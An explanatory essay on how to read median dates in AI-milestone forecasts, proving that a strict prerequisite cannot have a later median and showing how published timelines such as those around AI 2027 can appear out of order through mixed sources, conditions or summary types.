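# Median dates for ordered AI milestones: when they can fall out of order, and how to check that a set of timelines is consistent

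## What does a median date for an AI milestone mean?

People who forecast AI progress often publish a list of milestones, from the automation of coding to superintelligence, with a median date for each. Sometimes a milestone's median date is years earlier than the date for something it seems to require. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what a median date means.

### From probabilities to a date

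A milestone is a defined event in AI progress whose arrival date someone is trying to forecast. Because that date is uncertain, forecasters usually spread probability over many years. A convenient way to write such a forecast is as a cumulative probability, F(t), which is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. F(t) can rise or stay level as t moves later, but it cannot fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035.

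The median date is the first date at which F(t) reaches 50%. Other percentiles are defined the same way, so the 10th percentile is the first date at which F(t) reaches 10%. Here is an invented forecaster's view of two milestones, X and Y. The curve for X first reaches each dated figure in the year given.

| Probability of arrival by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
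| Milestone X | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Milestone Y | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 39% | 40% |

For X, the 10th percentile is 2028, the median is 2033 and the 90th percentile is 2060. The median means that the forecaster gives X a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2033, not that they predict it will arrive that year. The other 50% covers all later arrival dates and the possibility that X never arrives, which has a 5% probability here. X still has a median, but it has no 96th percentile because the forecaster gives it only a 95% chance of ever arriving.

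Y has a 40% chance of ever arriving, so its F(t) never reaches 50% and Y has no median date, not even a very late one. If Y does arrive, it may well arrive soon, because more than half of that 40% falls before the end of 2033.

Forecasters who see a sizeable chance that a milestone never arrives can still quote a date if they separately forecast whether it will arrive and when it would arrive if it did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. AGI meant, roughly, an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming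 it does, the experts' median forecasts were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly those views would put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their overall probability would pass 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, since by 2065 it would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The year 2050 is therefore the median of a conditional forecast, which assumes that AGI arrives this century.

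The median is also usually later than the most likely single year, though readers tend to treat them as the same. Forecasts of AI dates are lopsided because a milestone that is still ahead can't arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario of very fast progress, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave an all-things-considered forecast for automated coding. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before his median of mid-2032, and his 90th percentile was 2085, more than fifty years after it.

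A long tail of late dates shifts the average much more than the median. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts for the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or "never". The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. If a forecaster puts any probability on "never", their forecast has no average date.

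The 2040 date is a median of medians. Each respondent gave the year by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and 2040 is the median of those years. Many published medians are of this kind. This doesn't change how to read a single date, but it matters a good deal to whether the dates in a list are consistent with each other.

### Six milestones and their wording

A date means little without the exact event it refers to. Two much-quoted milestones come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, working without help, outperform people at every task and also cost less. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when people could build machines to carry out any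 occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 but for FAOL only in 2116, even though the two milestones sound nearly equivalent.

The other four come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder (AC) as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This compares AIs alone with humans alone, so human coders might still add something by working alongside an AC.

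A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the test as whether a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AIs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more technical definition based on "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions and at choosing and learning from experiments. Under that definition, a SAR must match a project whose researchers are all as skilled as its best researcher, and must also qualify as an AC.

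Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In the model, a system meets this standard if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

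Publishers sometimes use the same label for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI", compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. The project's questionnaire defines HLMI, or human-level machine intelligence, as AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. Unlike the survey's definition, this one doesn't include physical work or require the machines to be cheaper than humans. Some of the seventeen-year gap may be real disagreement, but some of it surely comes from the different definitions.

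### Who publishes the dates

Surveys of researchers supply many of the dates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. These respondents know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are not experts in forecasting, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. To turn answers into dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so the average must have a median date even if some respondents doubted that the milestone would ever arrive.

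Panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the same experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) repeatedly. Forecasting platforms collect predictions continuously, and their medians can change quickly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

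The AI Futures Project instead uses a model to simulate the course of AI progress many times, varying the parameters to reflect the group's uncertainty. Each run yields dates for the milestones it reaches, and F(t) is the share of runs in which a milestone has arrived by date t. The group then adjusts the result by judgement. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Even without the whole curve, a reader can tell that his adjusted median is no later than January 2030, because F(t) is already above 50% at that date.

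The group's November 2026 forecasts can be read the same way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and his co-authors moved their dates much earlier. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of SAR before 2029. For TED-AI, they give a 35–65% chance before 2028. The median for SAR therefore falls no later than the end of 2027. The median for TED-AI also falls before 2028 if the chance is 65%, but if the chance is 35%, it falls in 2028 or later, or does not exist.

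Not everyone followed them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, a small difference that is enough to push the median into a later year. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and people with long timelines usually argue that progress beyond that point depends on other things, such as data from fields outside AI research. On their view, the SAR date could move years earlier without much change to the TED-AI date.

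### Coherence and accuracy

A set of probabilities is coherent if all of them could come from one probability distribution over possible futures. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to four futures: AC in 2028 and TED-AI in 2029 (30%), AC in 2031 and TED-AI in 2036 (30%), AC in 2035 and TED-AI never (25%), and neither ever (15%). Adding these up gives the probability of reaching each milestone by a given year. AC has a probability of 30% by 2028, 60% by 2031 and 85% by 2035, so its median is 2031. TED-AI has a probability of 30% by 2029 and 60% by 2036, so its median is 2036.

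A joint forecast gives probabilities for whole futures, like these four. Published forecasts usually give only a separate curve for each milestone, or just a date from each curve. These are coherent if some weighted list of futures could produce them. If that list contains no future in which TED-AI comes before AC, the TED-AI curve can never be above the AC curve, so the median date for TED-AI can't be earlier than the median date for AC.

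Forecasts can be incoherent even for a single milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving by 2035. No list of futures produces those numbers. If the forecaster treats them as fair prices, they will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AC arrives by 2030, and sell for 25 cents a ticket worth a dollar if it arrives by 2035. The 2035 ticket pays out whenever the 2030 ticket does, so the forecaster loses at least 5 cents whatever happens.

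Few people would contradict themselves so obviously, but they can do it in ways that are harder to spot. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the other half for the chance that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both sets of answers are points on the same F(t), and respondents were assigned to a version at random, so the two halves should have agreed apart from noise. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities. This doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, because each respondent saw only one version, but it suggests that many of them had no settled curve in mind.

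Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, because accuracy depends on how they compare with what then happens. The AI Futures Project's simulations are coherent by construction, because every probability is a share of the same set of simulated futures. Yet in August 2026 even the fastest version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. Lifland and colleagues worked out a factor of 1.7 from METR's report. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, but they took the miss as evidence that the model was wrong and looked for the error.

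Forecasts have often missed in that direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of outcomes and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters the furthest off. A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other even if they all underestimate the pace of progress.

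An incoherent forecast can also be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose AC arrives in 2027. A forecaster who had given it a 90% chance of arriving by 2028 and an 85% chance by 2029 was incoherent, but was much closer to the truth than one who had given a coherent 5% and 10%.

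## Can a prerequisite have a later median than the milestone that needs it?

A prerequisite can have a later median than the milestone that needs it, but not when a single coherent forecaster is certain that the prerequisite comes first and gives both dates on the same evidence and under the same conditions. This result is mainly useful for checking published forecasts. If the prerequisite's published median is the later one, at least one of those assumptions is false.

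### The proof

If milestone B strictly requires prerequisite A, then A arrives no later than B in every possible future. They may arrive on the same day, and A may arrive without B ever following, but B can't arrive in a future where A never does.

Choose any date t and collect all the futures in which B has arrived by then. A has arrived by t in every one of them, because A is never later than B. There may be other futures in which A has arrived by t and B hasn't. So the probability that A has arrived by t is at least as large as the probability that B has:

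F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) at every date t.

On a graph, B's curve never rises above A's, so when F_B reaches 50%, F_A must be at least 50% too. A's median therefore can't be later than B's. The same reasoning works for the 10th percentile, the 90th or any other. If B has a median, A must have one, though A can have a median when B has none.

Statisticians call this relationship between two curves first-order stochastic dominance. It holds as long as A never comes later than B, regardless of the shape of the curves, how long B usually takes to follow A, or whether A helps to cause B.

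Because the result covers every percentile, a forecast can fail the test even when its medians are in order. Suppose a forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 2028, 2032 and 2060 for A, and 2030, 2034 and 2050 for B. This forecaster gives B a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and gives A a smaller chance, which is inconsistent if B needs A.

### What an inverted pair of medians shows

The proof assumes that the order is strict, and that both curves come from one coherent forecaster and rest on the same conditions and the same evidence. Each of these four assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons.

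People often call one milestone a prerequisite for another when they mean only that it will probably come first. Whether any of the well-known AI milestones are strictly ordered depends on exactly how they are defined.

The two dates may come from different people. Suppose Alice's medians are 2035 for A and 2040 for B, while Bob's are 2027 and 2030. Both put A before B, but a list that takes A's date from Alice and B's from Bob will show A in 2035 and B in 2030.

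The two dates may be conditional on different things. If one is conditional on its milestone arriving this century and the other isn't, their probabilities are shares of different sets of futures. The prerequisite A can then have a lower stated probability by time t than the milestone B, even though every future with B by t also has A by t.

Lastly, the evidence may have changed between the two forecasts. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder (AC) was 2032. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must also qualify as an AC, in 2027. Combining the January AC date with the November SAR date would put the prerequisite about five years after the milestone that needs it, but Lifland never held both views at once.

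If a prerequisite has a later median than the milestone that needs it, at least one of the four assumptions fails, but the inversion alone doesn't reveal which one. Medians in the right order don't confirm any of the assumptions, since the dates could line up even if all four failed.

### If the prerequisite only probably comes first

Now suppose there are some futures in which B comes before A, including any in which B arrives and A never does. The futures with B by date t fall into two groups. In some, A has arrived by t as well, and the probability of these can't be more than F_A(t). In the rest, B has arrived and A hasn't, so B came first, and the probability of these can't be more than the total probability that B comes before A. Adding the two groups gives F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) + P(B before A), or

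F_B(t) − F_A(t) ≤ P(B before A).

So B's curve can rise above A's, but by no more than the chance that B comes before A. If that chance is zero, B's curve never rises above A's, as in the earlier result.

Even a small chance of reversal can allow a large inversion of the medians, because the bound limits the gap in probability, not the gap in years. For example, a forecaster might consider 100 equally likely futures.

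| Number of futures | A arrives | B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2045 | 2030 |
| 49 | 2045 | 2050 |

A has a 48% chance of arriving by 2028, and that probability doesn't rise again until 2045, so its median is 2045. B has a 51% chance of arriving by 2030, so its median is 2030. A's median is 15 years later than B's, even though A comes first in 97 of the 100 futures and the forecaster is coherent.

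In 2030, B's curve is at 51% and A's is at 48%. The gap of three percentage points equals the chance of a reversal, so the bound is as tight as it can be. Three points are enough to invert the medians because A's curve is flat just below 50%, so B's curve only has to be slightly higher to pass 50%.

Betting also shows why these forecasts are consistent. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if A arrives by 2030 and another pays a dollar if B does. The forecaster will sell the A ticket for 48 cents and buy the B ticket for 51 cents, so a trader who accepts both deals collects 3 cents up front. If A always came before B, that profit would be guaranteed, because the A ticket would pay out whenever the B ticket did. In this example, though, the trader loses a dollar in the three futures where B arrives by 2030 and A doesn't, and that expected loss of 3 cents cancels the profit.

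A real forecaster's curve could have a flat stretch like A's. Someone might think that current methods will either reach a milestone within a few years or fail. If they fail, the field would need a new idea, which could take decades. If the forecaster also thinks the chance of early success is close to 50%, a slight change in that chance can move the median by many years.

Flat stretches are more common at late dates. Lifland's end-of-2025 curve for automated coding rose from 10% to 50% in five years, then took more than fifty years to reach 90%. That later rise averages less than a point a year, so a 3% chance of reversal could shift one of the later percentiles by about four years. A small chance of reversal can therefore put 80th or 90th percentiles out of order more easily than medians, unless the curve is also flat near the middle.

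The bound also limits how early B's median can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is at most a 20% chance that B comes before A. When the probability that B has happened reaches 50%, the probability that A has happened must be at least 30%, so B's median can't be earlier than A's 30th percentile. If A has a 30th percentile of 2030 and a median of 2033, B's median can be at most three years earlier than A's. In the example with 100 futures, the chance of reversal is 3% and A's 47th percentile is 2028, so B's median could have been as early as 2028.

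Published curves also imply a minimum chance of reversal. If a forecaster gives B a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and A only 35%, they must think there is at least a 25% chance that B comes first. They would contradict themselves if they also called A a near-certain prerequisite. The medians alone give a much weaker result. If B's median is earlier, B reaches 50% on some date when A hasn't, so the chance of reversal is above zero, but it could be a tiny fraction of a percent even if the medians are decades apart.

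### Medians in order, milestones out of order

The opposite mistake is to conclude that A will probably come before B because A's median is earlier. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, with dates in years from now.

| Future | A arrives | B arrives | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 1 | Year 9 | A |
| 2 | Year 5 | Year 4 | B |
| 3 | Year 8 | Year 7 | B |

A's median is year 5 and B's is year 7, but B comes first in two of the three futures, by one year each time. In the third, A comes first by eight years.

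Comparing the whole curves doesn't show whether A always comes before B. A's cumulative probability reaches one-third in year 1, two-thirds in year 5 and certainty in year 8. B's reaches the same levels in years 4, 7 and 9. A's curve is never below B's, so every percentile is in the order that a strict prerequisite would produce.

The same dates can also be paired so that A comes first in all three futures: A in year 1 and B in year 4, A in year 5 and B in year 7, and A in year 8 and B in year 9. The separate curves for A and B are unchanged, so a forecaster who publishes only those curves leaves open whether A is certain to come first or will probably come second. To answer that, the forecaster needs to give a joint forecast, or at least the probability that A comes first.

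### Averages, most likely years and single runs

Mean dates also stay in order. If B is never earlier than A, the wait from A to B is never negative, so the average wait can't be negative and B's mean date can't be earlier than A's. But many forecasts of AI milestones have no mean, because they leave some chance that the milestone never arrives. Even a milestone that is sure to arrive has no finite mean if the probability of very late dates falls too slowly.

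A milestone's most likely year (its mode) can be earlier than its prerequisite's. In the following forecast, B always arrives one or two years after A.

| Probability | A arrives | B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2028 | 2030 |
| 30% | 2029 | 2030 |
| 40% | 2035 | 2036 |

The most likely year is 2035 for A (40% probability) and 2030 for B (60%). A list of most likely years would put the prerequisite five years after the milestone that needs it, even though the order is strict and the forecaster has made no mistake. The medians (2029 for A and 2030 for B) and the means (about 2031 and 2032) are in the right order.

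The modes are out of order because A's early probability is split between two years while B's falls in one. Grouping the years in pairs corrects the order. A then has a 60% chance of arriving in 2028–29, its most likely period, and B has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030–31. A forecaster can change the mode just by changing the length of the periods, whereas a percentile depends only on how much probability has built up by a date.

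A third kind of date comes from running a model once, with every parameter set to its own median. This date often differs from the median of many simulated futures, which modellers may also report.

Suppose A requires two steps, one after the other, and each step is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, independently of the other. The median for each step is 2 years, so a single run that uses these medians puts A in year 4. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within 4 years. The other five take 10 years or more, so the true median for A is year 10.

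A single run is one possible future, so its milestones are in order if the model enforces that order. They can appear out of order when someone compares dates from different summaries. Suppose B always follows A by one year. A single run gives A in year 4 and B in year 5, while the medians are year 10 and year 11. If someone compares A's median with B's date from the single run, A appears to arrive five years after B.

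### How a most likely year became a delay

News coverage of *AI 2027* made this kind of comparison. The scenario has AI automate coding in 2027 and reach superintelligence later that year. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved to 2028, largely because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. The team's most likely year was still about 2027 at publication. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, gave 2028 as another possible date.

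The forecasts published alongside the scenario were later still. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, and a group of three professional forecasters gave 2033. The scenario's date and Lifland's median were therefore already three years apart when both were published.

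At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, and several newspapers reported a delay. The Guardian's story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* made the same comparison and described a delay of about three years.

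The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the newspapers had compared an old forecast of the most likely year with the output of a single run of the new model, using median parameters. The stories also implied that the results were Kokotajlo's view, but the parameters were Lifland's, which the website displayed by default. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

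Its like-for-like figures are for AGI, which it takes to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Newspapers' dates for superintelligence | 2027 (scenario) | 2034 (new model) |

Using the group's convention that a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and The Independent's figure of three years was a fair estimate. But subtracting the scenario's date for superintelligence from the new one gives a delay of seven years, at least twice the change in either forecaster's AGI median. Much of that difference already existed in April 2025 but was hidden by the choice of summary.

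Dates can also appear out of order when they are different kinds of summary. In January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035. Lifland had set this date about a year and a half earlier than the model's output, which was around the middle of 2036. The newspapers' date for superintelligence was 2034, from a single run that used Lifland's parameters. If both dates were read as medians, AI would appear to surpass the best humans at virtually everything before matching them. The two dates can't be compared because one comes from a single run and the other is a median.

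Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for AC earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, mostly because AI had been improving at coding faster than they expected. Their medians for TED-AI also became about a year and a half earlier.

By November the group had returned to 2027, in an update by Lifland and colleagues titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Despite the "After All", the new forecast was much stronger than the old one. In April 2025, 2027 was only the most likely single year for automated coding. In the update, the whole group gave better-than-even odds that AI would be able to take over the research as well by the end of 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

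## Which AI milestones are certain to come in a fixed order?

Few pairs of AI milestones have a strict order, meaning one that holds in every possible future. Many pairs appear in the same order in nearly every forecast, but forecasters can agree on an order that isn't certain.

### Definition, causation and expectation

The order of two milestones is certain when meeting one definition guarantees meeting the other. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt counts AI research and development (R&D) as fully automated when firing all the humans would slow it by only about 5%. Ajeya Cotra uses a similar test on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a limit of 25%. If both apply their tests to the same people and the same measure of progress, any AI that meets the 5% limit also meets the 25% limit, so the 25% milestone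 can't come later than the 5% one.

When one milestone helps cause another, their order is usually likely but not certain. Many forecasters expect automated AI research to lead to AIs with much broader abilities. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding speeds up experiments, automated research taste then makes them more productive, and after that AIs can improve their successors without human help. But human researchers using less capable AI tools might build a broadly capable AI before AI research is automated. The order is certain only if there is no other route to the later milestone, and a forecaster can rarely be sure of that.

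Sometimes people put one milestone first just because it looks easier, often because people find it easier. This is the weakest of these reasons.

If the order of two milestones is based on causation or expectation, they could happen in reverse, and even a small chance of that can be enough to reverse the order of their median dates.

### AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI

The AI Futures Project's four milestones make six pairs. Its definitions fix the order of only two.

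| Usual order | Main reason for it | Strict? |
|---|---|---|
| AC, then SAR | A SAR must also qualify as an AC | Yes, under the model's definitions |
| TED-AI, then ASI | An ASI does the same work to a higher standard | Yes, if both definitions cover the same work and set the same cost limit |
| AC, then TED-AI | Coding looks easier to automate than most expert work | No |
| AC, then ASI | The same | No |
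| SAR, then TED-AI | Automated research should speed up progress towards broader ability | No |
| SAR, then ASI | The same | No |

AC comes no later than SAR because a clause in the model's definition of SAR requires it. Without that clause, an AI with excellent judgement about experiments but mediocre coding skills might reach SAR before AC. The looser test for SAR that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 doesn't mention AC, so it doesn't guarantee this order, though AC would probably still come first because research involves a lot of coding.

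The everyday definitions of AC and SAR also depend on what a company would prefer, not only on what AI can do. Two companies with identical AIs might choose differently because one has better engineers or pays more for computing power. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected that no company faces the choice in the definition of AC, so there would be no way to settle a dispute about whether AC had arrived. Another reader said that labor laws make layoffs a poor measure. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weaknesses the first reader raised but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

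The forecasters disagree about how much ability AC requires. One of their measures is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the length required for AC was one year and Lifland's was 125 years, partly because they differed over how reliable an AC must be and how to count work that many people do in parallel. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moved the AC date in one version of the model by 14 months. Both forecasters can still be sure that AC comes no later than SAR, provided each uses the same definition of AC for both milestones.

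The model's technical definition of AC depends less on preference. An AI qualifies if, when put into a present-day project with 5% of the company's computing power, it would be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI.

ASI can't come before TED-AI if both definitions cover the same tasks. Suppose "virtually all" cognitive tasks means 95 out of 100. An AI that is far better than the best humans at 95 tasks is also at least as good as them at those tasks, so it is a TED-AI too. But someone might read "virtually all" as 95 tasks for ASI and 99 for TED-AI. An AI that was far better than the best humans at 96 tasks and hopeless at the other four would then be an ASI but not a TED-AI. A reader of the April update complained that the definition of TED-AI is useless without a figure for "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed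 of light, since 99% of that speed is much harder to reach than 98%.

The model does give a figure for both milestones, 95% of remote jobs. But a TED-AI must also be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the country's AI computing power. The definition of ASI doesn't repeat this limit, though the group presumably meant it to apply to both. Read literally, the definitions would allow an ASI that needed too much computing power to run at scale to arrive before any TED-AI.

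The 95% figure also leaves open whether SAR comes before TED-AI. AI researchers are a tiny part of the remote workforce, so an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs and still be unable to replace AI researchers. Greenblatt thinks AIs have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and are improving at these much more slowly than at carrying out tasks in general. If taste matters more in AI research than in most remote jobs, SAR could come after TED-AI, even though companies are working hard to automate their own research.

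A slight change of wording can make this order strict. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI both as AIs that can automate all white-collar work and as AIs that are better than top experts at "virtually all tasks". If a TED-AI beats top experts at all white-collar work, including AI research, SAR can't come later than TED-AI. If it beats them at only virtually all of that work, AI research could be an exception.

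The model links SAR to TED-AI by estimating general ability from ability at AI research, a step that the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". Tadepalli's objection that broader progress may depend on data from other fields concerns the same step. If Tadepalli is right, TED-AI could come long after SAR, but the order still wouldn't be strict.

### Cotra's six milestones

These four milestones have a partial order, meaning some pairs have a fixed order and others don't. A clearer example is Cotra's milestones, which concern what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans stopped working in it.

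A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without any humans, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when losing the humans would increase output. Chess is already at this stage, because a computer plays better alone than with a human partner.

Suppose a sector's output is T when humans and machines work together, M with machines alone and H with humans alone. The three milestones are then:

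| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | M > 0 |
| Parity | M > H |
| Supremacy | M > T |

Parity implies adequacy because H can't be less than zero. Supremacy implies parity if T is at least as large as H, meaning that humans produce at least as much with the machines as without them. Under that modest assumption, the order within a sector is fixed.

Machines can be very useful in a field without reaching adequacy, as farming shows. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. Without farmers, yields would fall by 100%, because nobody would operate the machines. On that estimate, if we set T to 100, then H is less than 10 and M is zero, so farming hasn't reached adequacy even though most of its output depends on machines.

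Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, factories and power plants. This gives six milestones and 15 pairs. Six pairs have a fixed order, three in research and three in production. The other nine each combine a research milestone with a production milestone, and their order doesn't follow from the definitions.

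There are 720 ways to arrange the six milestones without ties, but their definitions allow only 20. The definitions fix the order of the three research milestones and the order of the other three, so a forecaster can choose only which three of the six places the research milestones occupy, which can be done in 20 ways.

Cotra expects one of these 20 orders, in which all three research milestones come before any of the production ones. She thought AI research was already close to adequacy and would probably reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy no more than a year after that. The resulting AIs would probably need far less data than today's to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying enough AI.

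Redwood Research reports that Cotra's median dates for parity are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. Greenblatt's are early 2031 and late 2034, but his production milestone also requires AIs to reach parity at everything relevant to winning wars.

A forecaster could reasonably disagree with Cotra about the order of the nine open pairs. For example, someone who expects robots to improve quickly and research taste slowly might put production adequacy before research parity. But putting production parity before production adequacy would be a mistake.

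It may be hard to check afterwards which milestone came first. As Cotra points out, no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it, so research adequacy could arrive without anyone noticing.

Milestones can also look ordered when they aren't. AC is based on the same sort of comparison as AI R&D parity, but only for coding. Greenblatt gave AC a higher probability than parity in every year, and a reader asked whether AC shouldn't come after parity. The definitions allow either order. Suppose humans alone would produce 10 units of coding and 10 units of other research work, and that these simply add up. AIs that could produce 8 units of coding and 15 of other work would produce more than the humans overall, 23 to 20, but less coding. AIs that could produce 15 units of coding and 4 of other work would produce more coding but less overall, 19 to 20. Greenblatt's order is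 only an expectation, though it is more plausible than the reverse because AI has advanced so quickly at coding.

### Experts who disagreed about what comes first

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed experts at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports that 21 people took part and estimated when AI would reach each of four milestones:

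- passing the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to pass as human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild
- doing Nobel-quality scientific work
- going beyond human intelligence

The experts' median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary of the results, says the experts apparently agreed on little about the order of the four milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

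The experts had reasons for their different orders. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because an AI that could do such science would have to hide its superiority to pass as human. Another similarly argued that passing the test would take the same kinds of intelligence as the science, plus an ability to fake human quirks and irrationality. A third thought the schoolchild milestone might come first.

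This was a small group at a specialist conference, but their disagreement shows that people who had thought about the subject could find good arguments for opposite orders. It doesn't show which order was right. The one order they agreed on is the closest to being true by definition, since an AI that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do the other three things.

### The Millennium Prize problems

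The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks. Each respondent considered four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year".

The task with the latest median was "Millennium Prize", named after seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. It was the only one of the 39 tasks with a later median than HLMI, whose median was 2047.

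This result is strange because HLMI covers every task. If solving one of these problems counts as a task, the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task before they could do this one. But most of the people who gave a date for HLMI weren't asked about the Millennium Prize, so the result doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

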